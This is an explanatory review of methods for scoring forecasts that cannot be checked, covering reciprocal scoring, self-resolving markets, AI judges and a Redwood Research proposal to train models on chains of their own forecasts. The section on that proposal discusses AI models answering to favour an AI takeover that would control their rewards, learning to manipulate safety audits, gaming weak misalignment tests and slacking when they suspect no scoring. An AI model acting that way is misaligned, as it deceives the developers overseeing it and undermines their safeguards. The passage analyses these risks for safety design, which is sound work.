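Karger and colleagues tested whether real people behave like this, using questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they asked 1,479 people recruited online what ten quantities would be on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

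For each quantity, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Karger and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes based on accuracy, which the instructions described as a Brier score. In the reciprocal group, five $100 prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the superforecaster panel's. In the control group, five people won $100 each by lottery.

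The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where 0 is the control group's mean and one unit is its standard deviation. Lower values are better.

| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error over all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
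| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group did clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001) and about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40). Each group's standard error is about 0.05, so the true difference between the reciprocal and Brier groups could be as large as 0.15, which is most of the Brier group's 0.19 advantage over the control group.

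The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group over all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but this may be because Karger and colleagues measured error by adding up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five numbers. A forecaster minimises the expected error on that measure by giving the same number five times, so it favours narrow ranges even when a wide range is right. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. The training materials had also shown the reciprocal group an example in which the superforecasters gave a wider range than expected.

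A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, so participants were predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to be right. Participants were told instead that the panel's scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, but they were also told that the panel was known to be very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

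The participants seem to have taken this advice. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the panel's median than the reciprocal group's was, even though only the reciprocal group was trying to match the panel. This suggests that the reciprocal group mostly answered the original question and gave little thought to how the panel's opinion might differ from the truth.

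The experiment shows that people make an effort when their prize depends on agreeing with experts they trust. It doesn't test two panels scored only against each other, which is the situation in the model and for an organiser asking about 2100. Lehmann considers the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which an organiser scores each person against a combined forecast that the person expects to be better than their own. He adds that skilled forecasters might respond differently from online participants and be better at colluding.

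### Forecasts that nobody can check

In their second study, Karger and colleagues used two panels that predicted each other's forecasts. The panels forecast how US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Ordinary conditional forecasts can't easily measure such effects. A forecaster might expect more deaths if the government orders people to wear masks, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments tend to order masks when a pandemic is bad. Karger and colleagues therefore asked for total deaths if the government adopted a policy at once and nothing else changed, and compared this with a baseline forecast without the policy.

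In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks forecasting how many lives eleven policies and two combinations of policies would save. Each person's prize depended on the average squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly by lives saved, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected the most effective option for 2020 to be a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they forecast would prevent over 40,000 deaths. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to have almost no effect.

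The teams' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they earned money for agreeing and had access to the same news stories and epidemiological models. Astral Codex Ten similarly points out that forecasters might match the best scientific paper on a subject just because they had read it.

Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with studies published later, and the results of several were consistent with the rankings. A study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom. But the forecasters considered a stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. The policies in those studies differed from the ones in the tournament, so the comparison proves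 little. Even a perfect match would not show that the scoring method had helped, because no comparison group answered the same questions without it.

The baseline forecasts were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. Nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. These errors show that two teams of proven forecasters can agree closely and both be far off. They don't show that the estimated effects of the policies were wrong, because an error in both the baseline and the policy forecast partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

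### Bias, private information, laziness and collusion

Nineteen of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues had anticipated most of the reasons these seven gave, and they suggest remedies for four problems.

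A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics has an incentive to report a lower number than she believes. Four people in the survey suspected the other team of some bias. The proposed remedy is to recruit forecasters with records of good calibration, so that nobody has a reason to expect a bias. This is harder for long-range AI questions because nobody has a record on them.

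Private information causes the opposite problem, because a forecaster may know something useful and leave it out. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in a language few people read. They propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person has only a 1% chance, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time. The person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. If an unusual argument about AI took someone years to work out, the other team would probably not find it, and a member who did would probably not persuade enough teammates.

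To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues would choose people who value their reputation for careful work, require regular contributions to the team's discussion, and have outside judges award prizes for the best written reasoning. But the discussion can also provide a shortcut. Seven people in the survey said that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The tournament's website displayed that median after the first four days, so forecasters could easily copy it.

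Two friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. To make this harder, organizers can keep the teams anonymous, monitor how people reach their forecasts, and either use more than two teams or compare each person with randomly chosen members of the other teams. But forecasters can still coordinate without any contact by settling on a well-known forecast that they can all look up, such as the Metaculus date for AGI.

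In an experiment Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers repeatedly report a simple signal and paid them for matching each other under a more elaborate rule. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more honest. Collusion was easy in this experiment because the workers played the same game many times and honest reporting took no effort that a reward could have encouraged. Still, the result shows that paying for agreement can be worse than paying a flat fee.

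### Feedback while a question is still open

Scoring people against each other also lets an organiser give them regular feedback before the outcome is known. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* with 891 online workers, who forecast 18 events in sport, politics, economics and entertainment over seven days in October 2018.

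They designed their payment rule so that workers could not earn money by giving the same answer to every question. It rewards a worker for agreeing with others on the same question and subtracts a penalty for agreeing with others' answers to different questions. A worker who says 90% every time loses as much in penalties as they gain in rewards.

| What workers received | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
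| Payment for accuracy at the end | 0.275 |
| Daily payment for agreement | 0.280 |
| Payment for accuracy, and a daily ranking by agreement | 0.274 |
| Payment for accuracy, and daily payment for agreement | 0.283 |

Daily payments for agreement made people return more often and update their forecasts more, but didn't make them more accurate. All four groups scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Combining the forecasts with the best method lowered the scores to between 0.11 and 0.17. The differences between the groups over all the questions were still not significant. On the easier questions, and on those where news kept arriving, some ways of combining the forecasts gave significantly worse results for the two groups with daily payments than for the other two.

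Mandal and colleagues recommend the daily ranking, arguing that it increases engagement and should therefore improve accuracy over longer periods. But workers who received the ranking came back less often than those paid only for accuracy. The ranking group made more updates only in a comparison of the 75 most active people in each group. Lehmann objects that a seven-day study provides no evidence about long-term forecasting, which seems fair.

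The most encouraging later evidence in Lehmann's review is a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues of forecasts of unlikely events. People were more accurate with proxy scoring than with no incentive, and proxy scoring worked as well as the Brier score. This supports the main result of the first experiment by Karger and colleagues, but it isn't a replication of reciprocal scoring between two panels. In a 2018 study by Court and colleagues, people forecast Australian box-office takings and were rewarded for being close to the group's median. Their forecasts were better than random guesses but much less accurate than those they made when paid for being right. The two sets of forecasts covered different questions, so the payment rule may not explain the gap.

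Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, make more modest claims for scores of this kind. They call the scores a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias in forecasts, or help predict things that can be checked. They suggest asking every long-run question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's median, so that forecasters get feedback on the second answer within days. An organiser could also use the two answers for pivoting, as long as people answer the first question honestly even though any reward for it is decades away.

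No one knows whether the people who do best on the second question are also better at forecasting AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, scored participants on how well they predicted their peers' answers to two questions. Only four of about 50 correlations between this skill and their other answers were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Three of the four came from closely related questions, on which participants who predicted their peers better expected the number of digital minds to grow faster. Two questions are too few to measure the skill well, so the survey could easily have missed other links.

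## Letting a later forecaster or judge settle the question

In reciprocal scoring, two panels predict each other, and neither knows more than the other. An organiser could instead score each forecaster against a later person who sees her forecast and has extra evidence. If both start from the same prior, the martingale rule applies between them just as it does to one person over time. The later person knows everything the earlier one knew, so the earlier one's best guess of the later forecast is her own probability, and she gains nothing by moving her forecast towards what everybody already believes.

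### Markets that pay by the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, built a prediction market on this idea. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own evidence and enters a probability. After every entry, the market closes with a small probability α. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

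r · ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

Each forecaster's payment is her logarithmic score minus the previous forecaster's, averaged as if the event had probability r. The last k forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too little evidence arrives after them.

Suppose the question is whether a safety rule prevented a serious AI accident, which nobody will ever know for certain. The forecast starts at 50%, each person has a separate source that is right 80% of the time, and k is 2. The market happens to close after the fifth person.

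| Person | Her source says | Her forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.45 |
| 2 | Yes | 94% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 80% | −0.14 |
| 4 | Yes | 94% | Flat fee |
| 5 | Yes | 98.5% | Flat fee |

The third person was honest and lost money through bad luck. Given her evidence, the 94% forecast was too high, and she could expect to earn 0.11 by lowering it. If she had pretended that her source said "yes", her expected payment would have been slightly below zero.

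The flat fee is there because a forecaster can sometimes profit by misleading the person she has to match. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's evidence leaves her at either 49% or 99%, and the person who follows her knows almost nothing. If she is at 49% and says so, the follower stays near 49% and she scores −0.69. If she falsely says 99%, the follower believes her and she scores −0.055, because two people who agree on a forecast near 99% score higher than two who agree on one near 50%.

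Each later source weakens the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough independent evidence arrives afterwards. Their formula for a sufficient k gives 6 when every source is right 80% of the time. If a forecaster's own source is right 80% of the time but the people who come later are right only 55% of the time, it gives 238. With k at 6, an organiser who wants to score about 20 people would set α to 1/26. The market would then average 26 people, and each would have about a 21% chance of getting the flat fee.

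Forecasts close to 0% or 100% need more later evidence than this. Suppose the forecast is 1.5% and the next person's source says "no", which should lower it to 0.4%. If the market closes two people after her, she can expect to earn about twice as much by pretending that her source said "yes". However large k is, this kind of lie is profitable at some low enough probability, so the design is least reliable for questions like the chance of human extinction.

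The proof also needs several assumptions:

- Everyone is rational, doesn't mind risk, and starts from the same prior, and everyone knows this.
- Each possible piece of evidence leads to a different forecast, so that later people can work out what earlier ones saw.
- Once the truth is fixed, people's evidence is independent.
- Everybody's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is decisive.

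Only the last of these assumptions goes beyond what theorists usually assume about ordinary prediction markets. But when the assumptions fail, an ordinary market still pays people who turn out to be right, and this one may not. Suppose that 60% of the people in the market give AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, the other 40% give it 10%, and they have all heard each other's arguments. If everyone else is honest, the last forecast will be either 90% or 10%, and 58% on average. Each person then does best by entering 58%, even though none of them believes that number.

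In many schemes of this kind, people can also earn money by all giving the same answer without looking at any evidence. Here, everyone after the first person earns nothing by doing so, because the payment is for improving on the previous forecast, and ln(q/q) is zero. The first person is paid for moving the forecast from its starting point. If everyone enters 99%, she receives 0.64, compared with an expected 0.19 for honesty in the example. A group that could agree in advance to share her winnings might still be tempted to do this.

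Nobody has reported a test of this market. Srinivasan and colleagues call for one, and Lehmann gives complexity as the main reason there is so little evidence on such schemes. People can't respond to an incentive they don't understand, and few would see from a formula with two logarithms that it rewards honesty.

### Markets that resolve to their own price

A simpler design pays traders according to the market's own closing price. If a "yes" contract closes at 70 cents, it pays 70 cents. The theory behind this design is much weaker, because the contract has no value apart from what other traders will pay. If all the traders expect a closing price of 90 cents, it makes sense to pay up to 90 cents, whatever the question is, and the same is true of 10 cents.

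Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, recognise that a self-resolving market could turn into Keynes's beauty contest, but suggest that it won't, because traders need something to coordinate on and the question itself is the only thing they can all see. They also note that stock markets have no final event that reveals the correct price, yet traders still pay attention to company profits. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because a share entitles its owner to part of those profits.

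Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested their suggestion with six people and ten virtual urns of black and white balls. For each urn, they randomly assigned three people to a market that paid by the true share of black balls and three to a market that paid by its own closing price. Traders in both markets received the same five random draws from the urn, one a minute. The markets closed at a random moment between one and two minutes after the last draw, so that nobody could be sure of making the final trade.

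The average squared error was 0.012 in the markets that paid by their own price and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from one urn, which contained 28% black balls, but the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that urn, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij's later and larger experiment, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, also found the two kinds of market about equally accurate.

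These results show that people don't automatically start guessing about each other. One participant in the first experiment said it wasn't clear what else to do but follow the draws. But Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had told traders that the price represented the market's judgement of the probability, which may have encouraged them to answer the question. There were also no published forecasts about the urns for traders to coordinate on, while a market on the arrival of AGI would have plenty.

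Neither experiment establishes what happens when someone wants the price to be wrong. In an ordinary market, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth gives others a chance to profit by pushing it back. In a market that resolves to its own price, they profit only if the correction lasts until closing. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues is somewhat safer because nobody knows who will be last. Even so, if one participant in 20 is a manipulator, the manipulator has a 1 in 20 chance of making the forecast that determines everyone's payments. Honest participants may also have believed an earlier false forecast.

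### Predicting a judge who checks a random sample

A trusted judge who studies the question would be a better reference than the last trader, but good judges are slow and expensive. One solution is for the judge to examine a random sample of the questions. Forecasters who don't know which questions the judge will pick have a reason to be honest and careful with all of them. The prizes have to be larger to make up for the unchecked questions. If the judge examines one in ten, each prize must be ten times as big to give the same expected reward.

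An exploratory project on Foretold, an online forecasting platform, tried this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than that of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each and recorded a first estimate. Nineteen recruited forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and earned more the further they beat the group's combined forecast. Van Nostrand chose eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours researching them.

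All the answers were probability distributions. The combined forecast had an average log score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that happened. Van Nostrand's first estimates scored about −4, similar to giving a 5% chance to an event that happened, as did a group of online workers who answered the same questions later. The project used base-2 logarithms, so these scores are not comparable with the log scores given earlier.

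The project was meant to show that the method could work, and it did. However, once the organisers included the value of everyone's time, a combined forecast cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Money spent on the forecasters bought about 73% as much information as the same amount spent on her would have. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been better value.

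The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions. The organisers removed all predictions and opinions but left the sources and models, so the forecasters partly chose the evidence that she used. She saw the full comments afterwards and changed none of her answers.
- The log score heavily punishes narrow distributions that turn out to be wrong. The forecasters could see her three-minute estimates, and may have improved on them largely by being less certain.
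- The online workers didn't know who the judge was, spent less time on the task and used simpler distributions. The organisers added this group only after the first part was over.
- Eight claims is a very small sample.

A more basic problem is that the project treated Van Nostrand's conclusions as the truth. She was consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and forecasters who know her well will predict her mistakes. The organisers proposed also asking forecasters for their own opinions, and giving more weight to people who predict the judge accurately but disagree with her. This resembles the weighting that Martinie and colleagues used, with the judge in place of the crowd.

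### AI models as judges

An AI model can examine thousands of questions for very little money, which would make random sampling unnecessary. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes writing a particular model and prompt into a prediction-market contract at its creation. Traders could inspect both before betting, and nobody could bribe the judge or change the rules later. One of Hall's examples of human failure is a contract on when the US government shutdown would end. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the official website named in the contract didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had picked the right day lost.

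AI models are already fairly good at settling questions with clear answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and settle them months later with about 95% accuracy. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites an earlier system that got 99.7% of sports questions right but only 84% to 85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency.

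Disputed questions are a harder test. Polymarket sends these to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote on the answer. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave 259 such disputes to five AI models, asking each model three times. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the vote on 89.6% of them, and the worst, a search version of GPT-4o, on 71.4%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but some may have seen later reports. The paper also doesn't show how often a simple rule, such as always answering "no", would have matched the vote. These models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

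It isn't clear, though, what doing better would mean here, because the vote itself may be wrong. One dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC called the outfit a suit, but some traders objected that it had no tie or wasn't a matching set. The token holders decided that it wasn't a suit, so a model that agreed with the BBC would be marked wrong.

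Organisers can't easily avoid questions that lead to disputes either. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to predict which markets those were. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) applies the idea to the question of which of two language models is better. Traders can bet on the answer and submit test questions, which the market uses to decide the winner. Because traders have a reason to submit misleading questions, the paper proposes having a language model check them and requiring a deposit from submitters where necessary. It rejects verifying evidence by paying people for agreement.

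### What a forecast of a biased judge measures

Hall argues that an AI judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its known habits. This protects traders but not people who use the price as a forecast. Suppose traders think there is a 20% chance that some AI system will clearly count as AGI by 2030, a 50% chance that none will, and a 30% chance of a debatable case. If the contract names a model that resolves 90% of debatable cases as "yes", the price should be 47 cents. If it names a stricter model that resolves only 10% of them as "yes", the price should be 23 cents, even though the traders' beliefs about AI are the same.

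Even random mistakes distort forecasts. If a judge gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the truth is, then a forecaster who believes p should report

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

The table shows the best report for three error rates, close to those of the AI judges above.

| Forecaster's belief | Judge wrong 0.3% of the time | Judge wrong 5% of the time | Judge wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
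| 1% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 23% | 29% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 86% | 78% |

An organiser who knows the judge's error rate can work backwards from a forecaster's report to their belief. If she doesn't know it, small probabilities are almost impossible to interpret. A report of 5.9% implies a belief of 1% if the judge is wrong 5% of the time, but a belief of zero if the judge is wrong 5.9% of the time.

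If the AI judge is fixed, traders can also test it on imaginary news reports, find out which ones produce a "yes", and then try to get something similar published. Hall accepts this risk and suggests using many independent sources. On a question that doesn't depend on new events, such as whether a historical claim is true, traders could run the judge today and copy its answer, so the price would contain no more information than the model's output.

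A future model would avoid this and might be a better-informed judge, as in the design by Srinivasan and colleagues. But traders would then be betting partly on what that model will be like and who will control it. This is especially a problem for questions about AI, because a company could end up training the model that decides whether its own system counts as AGI.

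## AI models trained and tested on their own forecasts

A future model could also judge its own earlier forecasts. In April 2026, Arun proposed this on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as a way to get long-range forecasts from a model that works only for quick rewards. The model would repeatedly predict its own next forecast, and the developer would compare only the last forecast with the real outcome.

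### Breaking a long forecast into short ones

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually comes soon after the answer. The grader can wait a few weeks for a question to resolve and then reward accuracy, but if the question takes three months to resolve, the grader may have to reward answers for looking good instead.

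Arun imagines a model called Requiem that has had this kind of training. Its one-month forecasts beat those of the best humans. Its three-month forecasts come with more polished reasoning but turn out badly, even on points that its short-range record suggests it should get right. Requiem can forecast well three months ahead, but its training never rewarded it for doing so. Arun's method is meant for the case where Requiem is a "myopic fitness-seeker", a model that pursues reward, or something similar, only within a short period. It would not help if Requiem were short-sighted but pursued something else, such as flattering people.

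Under the chain, a myopic fitness-seeker can earn a reward for accuracy every month. The table shows how this would work for an election on 7 November, using invented forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning. The penalty is the squared difference between the two numbers.

| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | What the developer compares it with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say in September about its October forecast | 55% | The September answer, 60% | 0.0025 |
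| 7 September | Its October forecast | 60% | The October answer, 70% | 0.01 |
| 7 October | The election result | 70% | The result, a win (100%) | 0.09 |

The argument that the model should forecast honestly starts at the election and works backwards. In October the model is scored against the real outcome with a proper scoring rule, so it does best by reporting its true probability. In September it does best by reporting the average October forecast it expects. If the October forecast will be honest, the martingale rule makes that average equal to the model's true probability in September. The same argument then applies to August. Arun would explain this to the model so that it could start forecasting honestly before any training.

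For a coherent forecaster, the penalties in the chain add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the August forecast. This is also the expected Brier score of the August forecast if the developer scores it directly against the result. So the chain splits an honest forecaster's expected penalty into monthly parts without changing the total.

The argument is weaker if the model can predict its own mistakes. Suppose it predicts that its October forecast will be 5 points too high. It should then add 5 points to its September forecast, because it is rewarded for matching the October one. Arun replies that the October model has an incentive to avoid the mistake, since the developer will compare its forecast with the actual outcome. This reply works only if the October model can spot the mistake as well as the September model did.

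### Temporal-difference learning

The chain closely resembles temporal-difference learning, an older method for training computer programs to predict. Richard Sutton set out its theory in 1988, using the example of someone who forecasts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. An ordinary learner waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. A temporal-difference learner adjusts on Tuesday, raising the forecast it will make on days like Monday, because Tuesday's forecast used more information.

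The rule for updating a forecast is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the forecast in the present situation and V(s′) is the forecast in the next one. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the forecast, r is any reward received in between, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. In the election example r is 0 and γ is 1, so the rule moves the August forecast part of the way towards the September one. With α at 0.1, a forecast of 55% followed by one of 60% becomes 55.5%.

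*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) presents the method as necessary for a program that keeps learning throughout its life, because such a program never sees the ideal values of its forecasts. It also discusses building new predictions that estimate the future values of existing ones.

A later forecast can be a better training target than the outcome. If the model's October forecast of 70% makes perfect use of the evidence, the election result adds only random noise to the training of its August forecast. *Learning to Predict Independent of Span* (2015) makes the general point that when an interim forecast exactly matches the expected outcome, later targets can be noisier but not more informative, so the learner should ignore them. When the interim forecasts are only partly trusted, the learner can train on a weighted average of them and the outcome.

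In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggested using a language model's later forecasts in this way before Arun did. Their reason is that similar events are rare. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a single outcome of 0 or 1 typically differs from that figure by 46 points. A later forecast that is consistently 10 points off is a better guide until the model can average about 21 similar outcomes. They warn that if a model is inaccurate, its later forecasts are poor training targets for its earlier ones.

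They would also use later forecasts on questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. Arun's argument for honesty doesn't extend to such questions, because the chain of forecasts would never reach an outcome.

### How a small bias grows

Some errors enter the chain of forecasts only once. If the model doesn't understand elections well, its October forecast will be poor, and the earlier forecasts will be poor for the same reason. Other errors enter with every forecast. Arun gives the example of a model that slightly prefers optimistic forecasts and knows that its later copies do too.

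Let q be the next forecast the model expects and p the forecast it reports. Besides its reward, the model gets a benefit of ckp from reporting p, where c is the direction of the bias and k its strength on that question. Under the Brier score the model maximises

−(p − q)² + ckp, which gives p = q + ck/2.

Each link therefore adds the same amount, and the error grows in a straight line. Under the logarithmic score the model maximises

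q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) + ckp, which gives p − q = ck · p(1 − p).

When ck is small, this multiplies the odds by about e^(ck) at every link, so the odds grow exponentially.

If ck/2 is 0.02, the model gains only 0.04 by moving from 0% to 100%, while the Brier penalty for being completely wrong is 1. The table shows the result after six links.

| Honest forecast | After six links, Brier score | After six links, logarithmic score |
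|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |

With the same bias, the logarithmic score does much better than the Brier score, even though Arun describes the growth as exponential for the logarithmic score and linear for the Brier score. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, each link adds at most half as much error under the logarithmic score as under the Brier score. The difference matters most for unlikely events, where the Brier score turns a 2% risk into a 14% one.

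Neither score would be safe for a five-year question with monthly links, because after 60 links the honest forecast of 2% would rise to 100% under the Brier score and about 19% under the logarithmic score. A developer should therefore use the longest links that still matter to the model.

Training should reduce the bias, because every biased forecast tends to be higher than the one that follows it. But for a question at 50% that resolves in six months, even an unbiased forecast typically moves by about 20 points a month, so the developer would need about 400 monthly comparisons to distinguish a 2-point bias from chance. The developer would need more if the bias pushed some forecasts up and others down.

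### Conditions and objections

The comparison with a real outcome is essential, because without it the model could answer 50% every time and match itself perfectly. The developer must also keep control of the comparison. When asked whether AI systems will take power from people, a reward-seeking model may give the answer those systems would prefer, on the reasoning that they would control its rewards after a takeover. Arun recommends using the chain only for events that will resolve well before any such takeover. Developers could also ask about earlier warning signs, such as the failure of safeguards around AI systems.

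Poor measurements cause a similar problem. Arun imagines asking a forecaster which method of detecting misaligned AI will prove most effective, when developers can measure effectiveness only on test models they have deliberately misaligned. The forecaster does best by naming the method that will work best on the test models, even if it would miss a real case of misalignment.

The model must also believe that the developer will keep his promise. If it suspects that it's in a test and nobody will compare its forecasts, it has no reason to be accurate. Arun thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time. This fits the earlier result that a constant chance of being scored doesn't change the best report.

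Developers should not train other AI systems to obtain favourable forecasts either. If they rewarded a model whenever the forecaster predicted that it would look safe in a later audit, for instance, the model could learn to manipulate the audit. Arun also requires that the forecast itself has little effect on the event. Meeting this requirement is a problem for every forecasting method, and the next section covers it.

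Readers of the proposal raised two main objections. The first is that it could build a far-sighted system out of short-sighted parts. Short-sightedness is attractive for safety because a model that optimizes only for the next month has little reason to make long-term plans. Each model in the chain would still optimize only for its next reward, but someone could use the chain to compare the predicted results of different plans years ahead. The objection seems right if an AI agent acts on the forecasts, but much less worrying if people use them to answer a few questions.

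The second objection is that developers could train the model on past events instead. A language model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff date, so developers can ask the model about those events and reward accurate answers immediately. To cover several years, they could start with a model trained only on older text.

This is simpler than a chain and probably better for questions a year or two ahead. But Lee, Yang and colleagues point out that older models are less capable and have less information about recent trends. The approach also can't provide practice on twenty-year forecasts. A model that learned to be accurate because the developer already knew the answers might stop forecasting as well as it can when asked about 2045, unless it couldn't distinguish such questions from those with known answers.

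Arun reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have tested a self-forecast chain on real questions since. Developers have tried the alternative many times.

### Reinforcement learning on past events

Training on outcomes improves forecasts, even for small models. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on prediction-market questions and news headlines. According to Lee, Yang and colleagues, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.214 to about 0.197, level with OpenAI's much larger o1. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model forecast better than a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

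Both projects used questions with fixed answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted a model that could generate its own possible answers to questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They used a language model to write roughly 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 52,000. More than 40% of the questions chosen at an intermediate stage contained their own answers. Training on the questions without removing such clues made the model's forecasts worse.

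For each question, the model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. The basic reward is 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is a proper score, but under it the model answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so the model had little incentive to look for one. Chandak and colleagues added a point for every right answer, which raises the average reward for that guess to 0.11 and leaves the best value of q unchanged. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

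The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, its probabilities scored better than those of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, although some larger models answered more questions correctly.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, which later featured in its best team of forecasters. Training on about 10,000 questions raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on the 100-point scale used for that team, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran to December 2025, so the model could have picked up some information about what happened after the test forecasts.

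Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because the Brier score's penalties have an upper limit. If a developer chose the Brier score for its stability and then built a self-forecast chain, bias would build up faster.

In these projects, training didn't teach the model how to search for evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model run its own searches while it learned from more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and it averaged 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. It did better than the four leading models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, with all of them using the same search tools.

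A small detail of training can remove a proper score's incentive to report honest probabilities. A popular method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards within the group. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that this division changes the probabilities a model learns to report. Those probabilities get worse, while the number of right answers hardly changes.

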